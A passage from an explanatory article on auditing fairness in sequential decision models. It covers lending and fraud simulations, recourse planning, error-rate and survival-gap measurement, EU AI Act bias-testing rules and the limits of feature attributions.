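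$$q(s^+)-q(s^-)$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the two values of the attribute. The term $q(s)$ is the chance of a favourable decision at the final step when the model makes every decision and the effect of setting the attribute to $s$ travels only along chosen causal paths. These paths run through earlier decisions and through features that the decisions can change or that should not count as justified reasons. Paths through justified features that only outside forces change are excluded.

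To compute the gap, the auditor draws initial features for each value of the attribute, then repeatedly runs the model to get a decision and updates the features until the final step. Hu and Zhang treat the attribute's direct effect on each decision separately, as short-term unfairness.

Hu and Zhang simulated loans to 5,000 people over five steps. Repayment improved a borrower's finances and default worsened them. The short-term gap of a model constrained to satisfy equal opportunity never exceeded 0.020, but its long-term gap grew from 0.080 to 0.352. With a demographic-parity constraint, the long-term gap grew from 0.180 to 0.481. Their own model reduced the gap from 0.040 to 0.002, but its accuracy fell from 0.801 to 0.692.

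They found a similar pattern in a four-step simulation based on 3,000 records of Taiwanese credit-card customers. Without a fairness constraint, the long-term gap grew from 0.038 to 0.433. Their model ended with a gap of 0.003 and an accuracy of 0.687, compared with an accuracy of 0.816 for the unconstrained model.

The five-step simulation also raised one group's finances by 1.0 at every step and the other's by only 0.2, regardless of the lending decisions. Some of the growing gap may therefore reflect this built-in drift rather than harm from the lending. Hu and Zhang also gave their method the true rule for how finances changed, which a real auditor would have to estimate. In some causal graphs, an auditor cannot calculate the effect along the chosen paths from observational data and could at best report a range.

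#### Separating the lender's effect from drift

Lear and Zhang use two imaginary policies to separate drift from the effects of decisions. The first refuses everybody. Under the second, people's circumstances change as they do under the real policy, but each gain in qualifications is counted as if the decision at that step had been a refusal.

Suppose group A gains 10 points under the real policy, 6 under the mixed policy and 4 if everybody is refused, while group B gains 5, 4 and 3. The direct effect of decisions is then 4 points for group A and 1 for group B, and the delayed effect is 2 points for group A and 1 for group B. The remaining gains, 4 points for group A and 3 for group B, are drift that would have occurred without any loans. The 5-point gap between the groups therefore consists of 3 points of direct effects, 1 of delayed effects and 1 of drift.

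In one set of lending simulations, training for long-term fairness changed the direct effect more than the delayed one. This suggests that a lender can correct its current decisions more easily than the consequences of past ones, though the evidence is from a simulated population.

#### Judging where people end up

*Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) applies the counterfactual test to a person's actual status after they respond to the decision. Two versions of the same person might receive the same prediction but end up in different positions because they can respond to it differently. $K$-step tier balancing, which *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) attributes to Tang and colleagues (2023), is a group-level alternative. It requires a person's underlying qualifications to be independent of the protected attribute after $K$ further decisions.

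A lender can fail either criterion because of differences that no lending decision caused. The criteria are more useful for judging whether a policy would reduce inequality than for proving that a particular refusal was discriminatory.

### Recourse over time

If the replayed history shows that earlier refusals have put an applicant at a disadvantage, the lender can change its model, help the applicant, or both. Algorithmic recourse is advice or support that would enable a person to get a better decision, such as a list of debts to pay off first. *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness* (2026) presents SCARF, a system that plans such help over several rounds without changing the decision model. SCARF predicts how each change would affect the person's other features and future decisions, and keeps the total help within a budget.

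The paper proves that spreading help over time is never worse than giving it all at the last step, if additional help has diminishing returns and some other conditions hold. For example, if $\delta$ units of help yield a gain of $\sqrt\delta$, giving four units at the last step yields a gain of 2, while giving one unit at each of four steps yields a total gain of 4.

One condition of the proof is that a person's features stay the same without help. The paper's simulated data don't meet this condition, because past decisions and a drift that differs by group also change the features. The proof therefore doesn't explain the experimental results, although it gives a reason to consider early support.

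In the simulations, SCARF reduced long-term disparities between the groups. A model constrained to satisfy demographic parity had smaller gaps at first, but its long-term disparities grew quickly. SCARF's disparities were smaller with larger budgets. The results are averages over 30 runs on synthetic data and on simulated histories that start from the Taiwanese credit data, so they do not show whether real applicants would follow the plans.

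Recourse takes time, so equal advice can still disadvantage a group that needs longer to follow it. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) proposes that recommendations count as fair only if they remain fair under any fixed time limit. Suppose members of group A need six months to qualify for a loan and members of group B need twelve. A comparison after a year would show no difference, but among people who needed the loan within six months, only those in group A could qualify in time.

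The lender may also replace its model while people are following its advice. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) finds that promising the advice will still work after such a change can increase disparities between groups. Looser requirements give people more actions to choose from. An auditor should therefore compare the time and effort that each group needs, as well as the share of people who receive a plan.

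Helping applicants does not make an unfair decision rule fair. If the lender refuses members of group B with ratings it would accept from group A, a plan to raise their ratings makes them compensate for the lender's mistake. Recourse is easier to justify when the current rule is sound but earlier decisions or circumstances have left people less qualified.

### Whether race or sex can change on its own

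All these calculations assume that a person's race or sex could have been different while something about the person stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this misunderstands social categories. In a causal graph, sex is a separate variable that produces effects such as choice of occupation. In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status, and removing them would change the attribute itself because they give the category its social meaning.

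The dispute affects the invented lender's calculation because raising the applicant's first rating from 4 to 6 assumes that the two-point difference is an effect of group membership that can be separated from the person. If unequal access to credit is part of what it means to belong to group B in that society, the data do not contain a separate person who would have had a rating of 6.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, similarly argue that anyone who discusses the causal effect of race must first specify what race is. A change of race could mean different skin colour, different parents, or a lifetime of different treatment, and each would produce a different history. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) reports the same criticism of Judea Pearl, who developed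 much of the theory behind these methods. Pearl describes the central question in an employment discrimination case as whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same, and critics reply that this reduces race to skin type.

Kusner and colleagues respond that researchers can intervene on one aspect of race. For example, an experimenter can randomise the names on job applications to change the race employers perceive. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this reply because they think it merely justifies an assumption that causal modelling needs.

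The name experiment is good evidence about an employer who reads names, whatever race is. But it cannot replace a counterfactual history, because changing the name on today's application leaves the applicant's past wages, schooling and credit unchanged. In the opioid study, the concern was that patients reported pain differently, and changing how the system perceived their ethnicity would not address that.

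*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes backtracking counterfactuals as another reply. The methods above change the attribute and keep the person's background factors fixed. With a backtracking counterfactual, the auditor instead infers what background circumstances would have gone with a different attribute, and so doesn't need to assume that race can change in isolation. But the comparison may then involve someone with a different background, which makes it harder to say that this particular applicant would have received a loan.

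Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal diagrams with constitutive ones, which show the social facts that make up a category. These diagrams lead to a different comparison for detecting discrimination, but they do not provide a formula for a step-by-step history.

An auditor can still use the reconstruction to support a modest claim. Rank matching, for instance, compares a person's treatment at each step with that of someone at the same percentile of the other group, given the same earlier decisions. The auditor can then report that the lender would treat those two histories differently, without claiming to know who the applicant would have been in the other group. Choosing the percentile as the measure of similarity is still a moral judgement. If group B's lower ratings come from past exclusion, comparing people at equal percentiles treats that disadvantage as something to correct,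 while comparing people with equal ratings accepts it as a reason for the decision.

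## Measuring the gap between groups and splitting it by cause

A counterfactual history estimates only how a model would have treated one person in another group, so to check a suspicion that a trace has raised, an auditor needs to count how many people in each group received a wrong decision. In the bank fraud study, for example, a large attribution to age led to an audit of false positive rates.

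### Error rates at each step

Suppose a trace suggests that a bank's fraud model raises the scores of older customers. If this harms legitimate customers, the model should produce more false alarms for older people, meaning that it flags more of their legitimate payments. Each quarter, the auditor checks 1,000 legitimate payments by older customers and 20,000 by younger ones, each by a different person. The model flags 2% of the younger customers' payments throughout the year. The gaps below are in percentage points, with 95% margins of error from the normal approximation:

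| Quarter | Older customers' payments flagged | Gap this quarter | Gap since January |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% | 0.0 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.9 |
| 2 | 3% | 1.0 ± 1.1 | 0.5 ± 0.7 |
| 3 | 4% | 2.0 ± 1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.6 |
| 4 | 5% | 3.0 ± 1.4 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |

At the end of the year, the cumulative gap, which measures what customers experienced over the year, is only half the quarterly gap, which measures how the model behaves now. After two quarters, neither gap is clearly different from zero.

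The auditor can also count false alarms separately for customers with shorter and longer histories. In the toy lender, the contribution of group membership rises from 0.20 after one month to 0.35 after three, so a model like this could treat the groups almost equally among new customers but quite differently among long-standing ones.

Measuring a gap in error rates does not identify its cause. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (van Schaik, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied models that predict death in intensive care and compared hospital units by how often staff recorded the lowest possible coma rating. Some staff enter that rating for sedated patients they cannot assess. In the units that used it most, an older model wrongly flagged 35.6% of survivors as likely to die, compared with 15.4% in the units that used it least. A newer model reduced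 these rates to 17.8% and 9.8%.

The newer model's false positive rates by race ranged from 14.6% for Hispanic patients to 17.5% for African American patients, a smaller spread than between units. If patients from one group went more often to units with this recording habit, the model could show a gap between groups even if it never received race. An auditor should therefore compare groups within each unit as well as overall.

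### Recovery after a refusal

Two groups can also differ in what happens after a bad decision. AIBias, a software package for the R language, measures recovery, the chance that an applicant refused in one year gets approval in the next, and retention, the chance that an approved applicant gets approval again. Its documentation uses an invented panel of 600 loan applicants over six years:

| Group | Approval rate | Recovery | Retention | Retention minus recovery |
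|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 0.775 | 0.656 | 0.821 | 0.165 |
| Black | 0.514 | 0.410 | 0.629 | 0.219 |
| Hispanic | 0.579 | 0.464 | 0.670 | 0.206 |

The recovery gap between White and Black applicants is 24.6 percentage points, which the documentation describes as the most consequential finding. A lender that ignored past decisions and approved 77.5% of White and 51.4% of Black applicants every year would have a recovery gap of 26.1 points, so most of the recovery gap could simply reflect the ordinary approval gap.

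The last column is better evidence that refusals compound. Compared with an approval, a refusal lowers the next year's approval rate by 21.9 points for Black applicants and 16.5 for White applicants, so the extra penalty for Black applicants is 5.4 points. AIBias calls this difference amplification and defines it as the gap among previously approved applicants minus the gap among previously refused ones. By that formula, the pooled figures give −0.192 + 0.246 = +0.054, but the documentation reports an average of −0.053. The sign appears to be reversed, so an auditor should recompute the value before interpreting it.

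Even a large extra penalty would not prove that the refusals caused it, because refused applicants may have had weaker finances to begin with. AIBias can adjust for income and credit score, but if a refusal lowers the score, adjusting for it removes part of the harm the auditor is looking for. It seems best to use the score from before the first refusal.

### Uncertainty for small groups

The size of the smaller group largely determines how precisely a gap can be measured. In the second quarter of the fraud example, doubling the number of younger customers would narrow the margin of error only from 1.08 to 1.07 points, while increasing the number of older customers from 1,000 to 4,000 would narrow it to 0.56.

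Very small groups need different methods. If the model raises no false alarms in 100 legitimate payments by members of a small group, the normal approximation gives a margin of error of zero. An exact calculation shows that the true rate could still be almost 3%, because a rate of 3% would produce no false alarms in about 5% of such samples. Van Schaik and colleagues did not print sample sizes beside their error rates, but they suggest doing so. Among racial groups, they found the highest accuracy for Native American patients, but readers cannot judge whether this was just chance without knowing how many patients there were.

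Repeated decisions about the same people add less information than decisions about new people. If 100 customers each make ten payments and the model treats all ten alike, the 1,000 payments provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the margin of error is about three times as wide as the usual formula gives. The auditor can account for this with a bootstrap, which draws customers at random with replacement, keeps all of each customer's decisions, recomputes the gap, and repeats the process several hundred times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty in the gap.

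### Attribute data and the EU rule

These measurements require the date and result of each decision, an identifier that links decisions about the same person, the later outcome, and the person's group at the time. A bank usually knows its customers' ages but may have no record of their ethnicity.

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. An auditor therefore needs an additional legal basis to measure a gap between ethnic groups. Age and sex are not special categories, so an auditor can measure a gap between age groups under the ordinary data protection rules.

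The EU's AI Act now provides one for many more organisations than before. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added Article 4a to the Act, and the change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or put them on the market.

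The new text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, lets those providers use special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It extends the permission to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, but only if the possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article specifically mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes the feedback loop in repeated lending. The European Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but Lewis Silkin reports that lawmakers restored the strict one.

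All users of the permission must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and the data have up-to-date security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
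- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The ban on access by other parties complicates outside audits. The safest arrangement is probably for the bank to run the auditor's code and return only totals, though the bank should take legal advice on this. Because the deletion rule affects audits that follow people for years, an auditor should save the counts for each group and step before the bank deletes the individual records, if the counts are large enough not to identify anyone.

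Article 4a permits testing for bias but does not require it of deployers or of providers of systems outside the high-risk category. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the main obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

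In December 2026, a bank may use ethnicity data to check a credit model under Article 4a, but the Act's high-risk duties do not yet require it to. Annex III, as adopted in 2024, covers credit scoring of individuals but exempts fraud detection, so a bank auditing a fraud model would rely on the wider permission for other systems. Discrimination law applies to both models regardless of these dates.

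### Outcomes seen only for approved people

Even with complete attribute data, a lender must approve a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. A gap measured only among approved applicants may not hold for all applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a gap of zero among approved people does not guarantee a gap of zero in the whole population for any of the three definitions they study. For equal opportunity, the measurement is uninformative. If a lender approves 40 of the 50 people in group A who would repay, but only 12 of the 30 in group B, the approval rates are 80% and 40%. But the records of approved borrowers include only people who were approved, so both rates are 100% in those records, and the gap is zero for any lender.

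Qualification parity, which compares the share of each group that would repay, can fail in the same way. If the lender approves 30 people from each group and 24 in each repay, the repayment rate among borrowers is 80% in both groups, even though 50% of all applicants in one group and 30% in the other would repay. A system trained to close the gap among borrowers could learn to choose similar-looking borrowers from each group without improving anyone's prospects.

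#### Predicting the missing outcomes

An auditor can instead train a second model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. The errors of this second model then enter the gap. For qualification parity, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}+(r_B\varepsilon_B-r_A\varepsilon_A)$$

where the gap is group B's rate minus group A's, $r$ is the share of the group that the lender refuses, and $\varepsilon$ is the average amount by which the second model overestimates repayment among those refused.

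Take a lender that refuses 50% of group A and 62% of group B, with a true gap of −0.20. If the second model overestimates repayment by 0.05 in group A and 0.20 in group B, the measured gap is

$$-0.20+0.62\times0.20-0.50\times0.05=-0.101$$

Prediction errors have halved the measured gap. If the second model had overestimated by 0.10 in both groups, the measured gap would have been −0.188, so most of the distortion comes from errors that differ between groups.

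According to Valdrighi and colleagues, the true gap stays within a tolerance if the measured gap and the error term are each at most half that tolerance. An auditor could therefore support a claim that the true gap is no more than five points by showing that both are at most 2.5 points. Any other pair of limits that adds up to five points would also work.

The error term is unknown because nobody saw these people's outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from applicants whom the lender approved at any earlier stage, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now refuses. For example, if a type of applicant makes up 30% of refusals but 10% of past approvals, each such borrower gets a weight of three. This method fails if the lender has never approved anyone of that type. The lender can solve the problem directly by approving a small random share of the applicants whom the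 model would refuse, though it has to accept some losses.

Demographic parity avoids the difficulty because it uses only decisions. False alarm rates in fraud detection are also fairly reliable. Suppose a bank flags 2,000 of 100,000 legitimate payments, and the auditor mistakes 50 undetected frauds for legitimate payments. The measured rate falls only from 2.000% to 1.999%. The share of fraud that the model misses is much less reliable. If the model caught 50 frauds and customers reported another ten, the miss rate appears to be 17%, but counting the 50 undetected frauds raises it to 55%.

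### Testing the gap by betting

An auditor who examines new figures every quarter can use the betting test of Chugg and colleagues, which stays valid however often the auditor checks. To apply it to false alarms, the auditor repeatedly draws one legitimate older customer and one legitimate younger customer. Let $F$ be 1 if the model flags the customer and 0 if it does not. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of $K_0=1$ and updates it after each pair:

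$$K_t=K_{t-1}\left[1+0.5\left(F_t^{\text{old}}-F_t^{\text{young}}\right)\right]$$

As in the earlier approval example, the auditor declares the model unfair if the wealth reaches 20. If the two false alarm rates are equal, the chance of this is at most 5%. Seven differences against older customers, with none against younger ones, give $1.5^7=17.1$, which is not enough, while eight give $1.5^8=25.6$. With one difference against younger customers, the auditor would need ten against older ones.

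#### How many pairs the test needs

False alarms are rare, so most pairs show no difference. If the false alarm rate is 5% for older customers and 2% for younger ones, 4.9% of pairs have a false alarm for the older customer only, and 1.9% for the younger one only. The logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.0067 per pair on average, so the test needs roughly 450 pairs.

With rates of 3% and 2%, the average growth is negative. The model is still unfair, but a stake of 0.5 is so large that the losses outweigh the gains. A stake of about 0.2 would work after roughly 2,900 pairs. Since the auditor doesn't know the right stake in advance, Chugg and colleagues adjust it after each pair using the results so far. It starts at zero, stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and can become negative if younger customers have more false alarms. The guarantee holds as long as the auditor sets each stake before seeing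 the next pair.

For this adaptive version, the expected number of pairs grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\Delta^2\alpha}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap and $\alpha$ is the error rate. Halving the gap therefore makes the audit somewhat more than four times as long.

If a regulator permits a gap of up to $\epsilon$, the auditor subtracts $\epsilon$ from the difference in each pair and plays two games, one for each direction. Each game has to reach 40 instead of 20 to keep the total error rate at 5%. The length of the audit depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance, so a three-point gap with a two-point tolerance is about as hard to detect as a one-point gap with no tolerance.

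#### Evidence and practical conditions

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance could produce. They used data on credit defaults, US census records and health insurance. Repeating a permutation test on each new batch at the same significance level sometimes detected an unfair model sooner than betting did, but only at settings where it also rejected fair models more than half the time. Making the level stricter with each batch reduced these errors but usually delayed detection.

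The betting test also worked on a model that became unfair after 400 steps, whereas the stricter permutation test rejected fair models too often once the data changed. For the census data, the paper gives the gap between groups as about 1.1, but a difference between two rates can't exceed 1, so that figure isn't a sound basis for judging how quickly the test would detect a realistic gap.

The pairs must represent the customers the claim is about. If the bank reviews customers in one region twice as often as their numbers justify, the auditor can give each of them half the weight. Chugg and colleagues prove that the test remains valid with such weights, even if the sampling policy changes over time, though the weighted test takes longer.

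Repeated payments by the same people also need care. An older customer who had a false alarm last week is more likely to have another this week, so the next bet is no longer fair even when the overall rates are equal. Drawing each customer only once avoids this.

After the test rejects fairness, an auditor should estimate the size of the gap from a fresh sample. The test tends to stop just after a run of differences in one direction, so the gap in the pairs seen so far will usually be larger than the true gap.

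### What the auditor gains from seeing scores

Some companies let an auditor see only decisions, while others also provide scores. Pitsiorlas and colleagues measured the effect of this access in June 2026, using networks that predict whether people earn more than $50,000. The auditor tested whether the gap between men and women exceeded five points, with at most 4,000 queries. In the third type of access they tested, the auditor saw logits, which are the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. These are the average numbers of queries over 20 runs for their better-trained networks:

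| Dataset and definition | Actual gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| California census, demographic parity | 0.092 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult census, demographic parity | 0.172 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| California census, equal opportunity | 0.020 | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329, inconclusive |
| Adult census, equal opportunity | 0.075 | 2,751, inconclusive | 2,757, inconclusive | 2,512, inconclusive |

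Using logits reduced the resources needed for the first audit by about 70%, but it did not help the equal opportunity audit. Equal opportunity considers only people with a positive true outcome, which leaves a smaller pool, and the gap of 0.075 on the Adult dataset was close to the tolerance. With decisions only, the equal opportunity audit correctly found a violation in 20% of runs and was inconclusive in the other 80%.

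A comparison test that used all 3,362 available cases was right every time, but the researchers calculated the correct answer from those same cases. The result does not show how well the test would work on new people.

Audits of scores or logits also compare group averages rather than decisions. Two groups can have different average scores but the same approval rate if the differences lie far from the approval threshold. A gap in average logits is a good reason to examine the decisions, but it does not establish a gap in approval rates.

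For one network trained to satisfy demographic parity, the choice of fairness definition mattered more than access. On the Adult data, its gap was 0.004 under demographic parity and 0.323 under equal opportunity.

### Splitting a gap by cause over time

Once an auditor has established a gap, the next task is to find out why it exists and whether the reasons change. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, does this for the time until an event, such as death after admission to intensive care. If $T$ is the time of death, the total gap at time $t$ is the difference in survival:

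$$\Delta_t=P(T>t\mid G=A)-P(T>t\mid G=B)$$

Three kinds of causal path can contribute to the gap in survival between groups. The direct path runs from group membership to survival without passing through the recorded clinical variables. The indirect path runs through those variables, for example if poor access to care makes one group sicker on arrival. The confounded path involves background variables, such as age, that vary with group membership but aren't caused by it.

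#### The formula

The method combines the groups artificially. Let $z$ stand for the background variables and $w$ for the clinical ones. The survival rate for a mixture of groups $i$, $j$ and $k$ is

$$q_t(i,j,k)=\sum_{z,w}P(T>t\mid G=i,z,w)\,P(w\mid G=j,z)\,P(z\mid G=k)$$

Here, patients have the background of group $k$, the clinical condition typical of group $j$ for that background, and the survival chances of group $i$ given both. For example, $q_t(A,B,B)$ describes patients who resemble group B on admission but then survive at group A's rates. Plečko's split is

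$$\Delta_t=\mathrm{DE}_t-\mathrm{IE}_t-\mathrm{SE}_t$$

with

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{DE}_t&=q_t(A,B,B)-q_t(B,B,B)\\ \mathrm{IE}_t&=q_t(A,B,B)-q_t(A,A,B)\\ \mathrm{SE}_t&=q_t(A,A,B)-q_t(A,A,A)\end{aligned}$$

DE is the direct effect, IE is the indirect effect, and SE is the spurious effect, which is Plečko's name for the confounded part. The minus signs appear because the direct effect changes B to A, while the other two change A to B. To avoid confusion, an auditor can reverse the signs of IE and SE so that the three contributions add up to the total.

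If the paths interact, the split depends on the order of the changes. The direct effect among patients with group A's clinical condition could differ from the direct effect among patients with group B's. As with Shapley values, the auditor should state the order and check whether a different order changes the conclusion.

#### The assumptions

The calculation requires that no unrecorded factor affects both group membership and clinical condition, or both clinical condition and survival. Group membership and background may share causes, but neither may cause the other, and no unrecorded factor may link either of them to survival. Each group must include patients with the full range of backgrounds and conditions, or the mixtures will describe people for whom there are no data.

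Another assumption concerns censoring, which occurs when a study stops following a patient before the event. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who are censored must have the same prospects as those still being followed. This is plausible when follow-up ends on a fixed calendar date, but much less so if sicker patients move to hospitals outside the study.

#### Results from Australian intensive care

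Plečko applied the method to 249,958 patients admitted to intensive care in 181 Australian hospitals between January 2023 and July 2024. Of these, 10,436 (about 4.2%) were Indigenous. The background variables were age, sex and the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode. The clinical variables were the diagnosis, a standard estimate of the risk of death, and whether the admission was planned.

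Non-Indigenous patients' survival advantage grew for the first three weeks and then shrank, and by day 180 the estimate slightly favoured Indigenous patients. After day 80, the 95% confidence interval included zero. An auditor who looked only at the total would probably have reported that the disparity had disappeared.

The separate effects are large and run in opposite directions. Indigenous patients arrived with more acute and chronic illness, and this indirect path lowered their survival by almost three percentage points after day 50. The reduction grew further up to day 180. This is a large effect in a population where fewer than 10% of patients died. The confounded path increasingly favoured Indigenous patients over time, probably because they were younger on average. The direct path also favoured them, and its effect grew until about day 50 and then levelled off.

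A direct effect is the part of the gap that the recorded variables leave unexplained, so it does not measure how hospitals treated patients. For instance, if the standard risk estimate overstated the danger to Indigenous patients, they would appear to survive unexpectedly well and the direct effect would seem to favour them. Plečko also warns that living in a remote area could affect both clinical condition and survival, and that genetic variation could be linked to both Indigenous status and disease, either of which would violate the assumptions.

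The results for readmission to intensive care were less certain. Patients who die cannot return, and the same hidden frailty can cause both death and readmission, so the censoring assumption fails. Plečko therefore repeated the analysis assuming weak, moderate and strong associations between the times to death and readmission. Indigenous patients had a higher burden of readmission, and the gap grew over time, but the intervals were too wide for firm conclusions about the size of the direct effect.

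#### A shrinking gap with a growing direct part

An invented hospital shows how a falling total can hide a worsening problem. The contributions are in percentage points, and positive numbers favour group A:

| Date | Survival, group A | Survival, group B | Total gap | Direct | Indirect | Confounded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Day 30 | 92% | 88% | 4 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Day 180 | 81% | 80% | 1 | 3 | 3 | −5 |

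The total gap falls from four points to one, but the direct part triples. The fall comes mainly from the confounded part, because group B is younger and its age advantage matters more over time. The hospital should look for something that affects patients after day 30 and is missing from the admission records, such as unequal follow-up care.

#### Outcomes in the data and scores from a model

Plečko's study examines which patients survived, not a model's predictions, so it cannot show whether a prediction model treated Indigenous patients fairly. To split a gap in a model's scores by cause, the auditor would replace $P(T>t\mid G=i,z,w)$ in the formula with the model's score for a patient with those inputs.

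This would avoid censoring, because every patient has a score immediately. Unrecorded causes of death would no longer matter either, since the score depends only on the model's inputs. The auditor would still need to defend the assumptions about how group membership relates to the background and clinical variables.

The direct part would instead measure the model's own use of the group code, and would be zero if the model did not receive that code and $z$ and $w$ included all its inputs. A direct part in the survival data would therefore not show whether the model used group membership.

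Plečko's method uses variables that stay fixed after admission, so an auditor of a sequential model would have to repeat the split at each step, with the history up to that step as $w$. In the version of the toy lender where group membership also raises the payment measure by 0.3 a month, the direct part of the score gap would be 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35 over the three months, and the indirect part would be 0.30, 0.45 and 0.525. In a hospital, the later history would also include treatments prompted by the model's earlier alarms.

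Splitting a gap in false alarms by cause is even harder, because the auditor must look only at patients who survived. Survival depends on both group membership and clinical condition, so this restriction can introduce collider bias, as it did among the engineering applicants in the earlier college example.

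## What an attribution can support in a fairness claim

A bank, a regulator or a court may act on the claims in an audit report, which are based on traces and measured gaps. Neither a large attribution to a protected attribute nor an attribution of zero is enough to prove whether a model is fair.

### Three explanations for a large attribution to age

In the bank fraud study, a large attribution to age prompted an audit that found more false alarms among older customers. Three explanations fit both findings. Older customers may be victims of fraud more often. The bank's records may be biased, for instance if staff check older customers' payments more often and so find more of the fraud. Or the model may rely on age more than the risk justifies, perhaps because it learned from a wave of fraud that has since ended.

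The invented figures below compare younger and older customers whose payments match on every other input:

| Explanation | Recorded fraud (younger, older) | Fraud found by random checks | Model's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real difference in risk | 1%, 2% | 1%, 2% | 1%, 2% |
| Biased records | 1%, 2% | 2%, 2% | 1%, 2% |
| Unjustified reliance | 1%, 1% | 1%, 1% | 1%, 2% |

With a younger customer as the baseline, age gets an attribution of 0.01 in every row, and the false alarms are also the same in every row. If the bank flagged every score above 1.5%, it would flag all the older customers in this example, including those whose payments were legitimate, and none of the younger ones.

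Comparing scores with recorded fraud reveals unjustified reliance on age, because in that case the model predicts more fraud among older customers than the bank has recorded. The comparison cannot distinguish a real difference between age groups from biased records, because the model matches the records in both cases. To tell these apart, the bank has to check random payments from each age group with equal care, without telling investigators the customer's age or score. It would need about 2,300 payments per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fraud rates of 1% and 2%.

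Even if risk really does differ by age, whether the bank may treat customers differently because of it depends on the fairness definition and on discrimination law. The auditor should also ask whether the model could predict the fraud without age, using another input such as signs that a stranger is controlling the customer's device.

### A zero can hide a gap or a direct effect

The toy lender's gap of 0.525 between groups persisted when group membership had an attribution of zero, because payments acted as a proxy for group membership. *FairLint-DL* (2026) reports a similar result for census income data. Race had an importance of 0.010 according to SHAP, a family of Shapley-value methods, but the ratio of favourable prediction rates between racial groups was 0.564, below the four-fifths benchmark of 0.8. The tool trains its own network on the user's data, so a company's real model might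 behave differently.

An attribution can also be zero when the model uses the attribute directly. Suppose a lender gives these risk scores:

| | Pays on time | Pays late |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group A | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Group B | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Suppose a late payer from group B is compared with a baseline applicant from group A who pays on time. Changing group membership before payment history lowers the score by 0.2, and changing it afterwards raises the score by 0.2. The Shapley value for group membership averages the two changes and is zero, even though the late payer from group B scores 0.7 and an otherwise identical one from group A would score 0.5.

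Developers can manipulate attributions to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute, as *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) points out.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that failures of this kind are unavoidable for a large class of methods, those that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the Shapley value's efficiency axiom. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions, as do the exact values that TimeSHAP estimates.

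The model must also come from a class rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way near the person's actual value and follow a simple piecewise linear function further away. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this condition. Finally, the input must be able to take a range of values around the person's own, and the baseline must include values outside the range the auditor is asking about.

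#### Why the proof works

Suppose three models each add a function of age to a function of the other inputs. The table gives the part that depends on age, with straight lines between the ages shown:

| Model | Age 40 | Age 65 | Age 70 | Age 75 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rising near 70 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Falling near 70 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Flat | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For a 70-year-old customer and a 40-year-old baseline, completeness and linearity make the attribution to age 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 in all three models. An auditor who sees only the zero cannot tell whether getting older would raise the customer's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Changing the value at age 40 to 0.1 raises the attribution to 0.2 without changing how any of the models treats people over 65.

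Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this construction. They show that, for any model behaviour on inputs near the person's and any attribution value, the class contains a model with both.

#### What "no better than guessing" means

Suppose the auditor uses attributions to decide whether the score rises or falls with age near 70. Let $s_1$ be the auditor's lowest chance of being right across all models that rise in one particular way, and $s_0$ the lowest chance across all models that fall in one particular way. The theorem states that

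$$s_0+s_1\le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0, so the attributions are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. This is a worst-case result, so an attribution may still describe a particular model correctly, but the auditor cannot know this without other evidence about the model.

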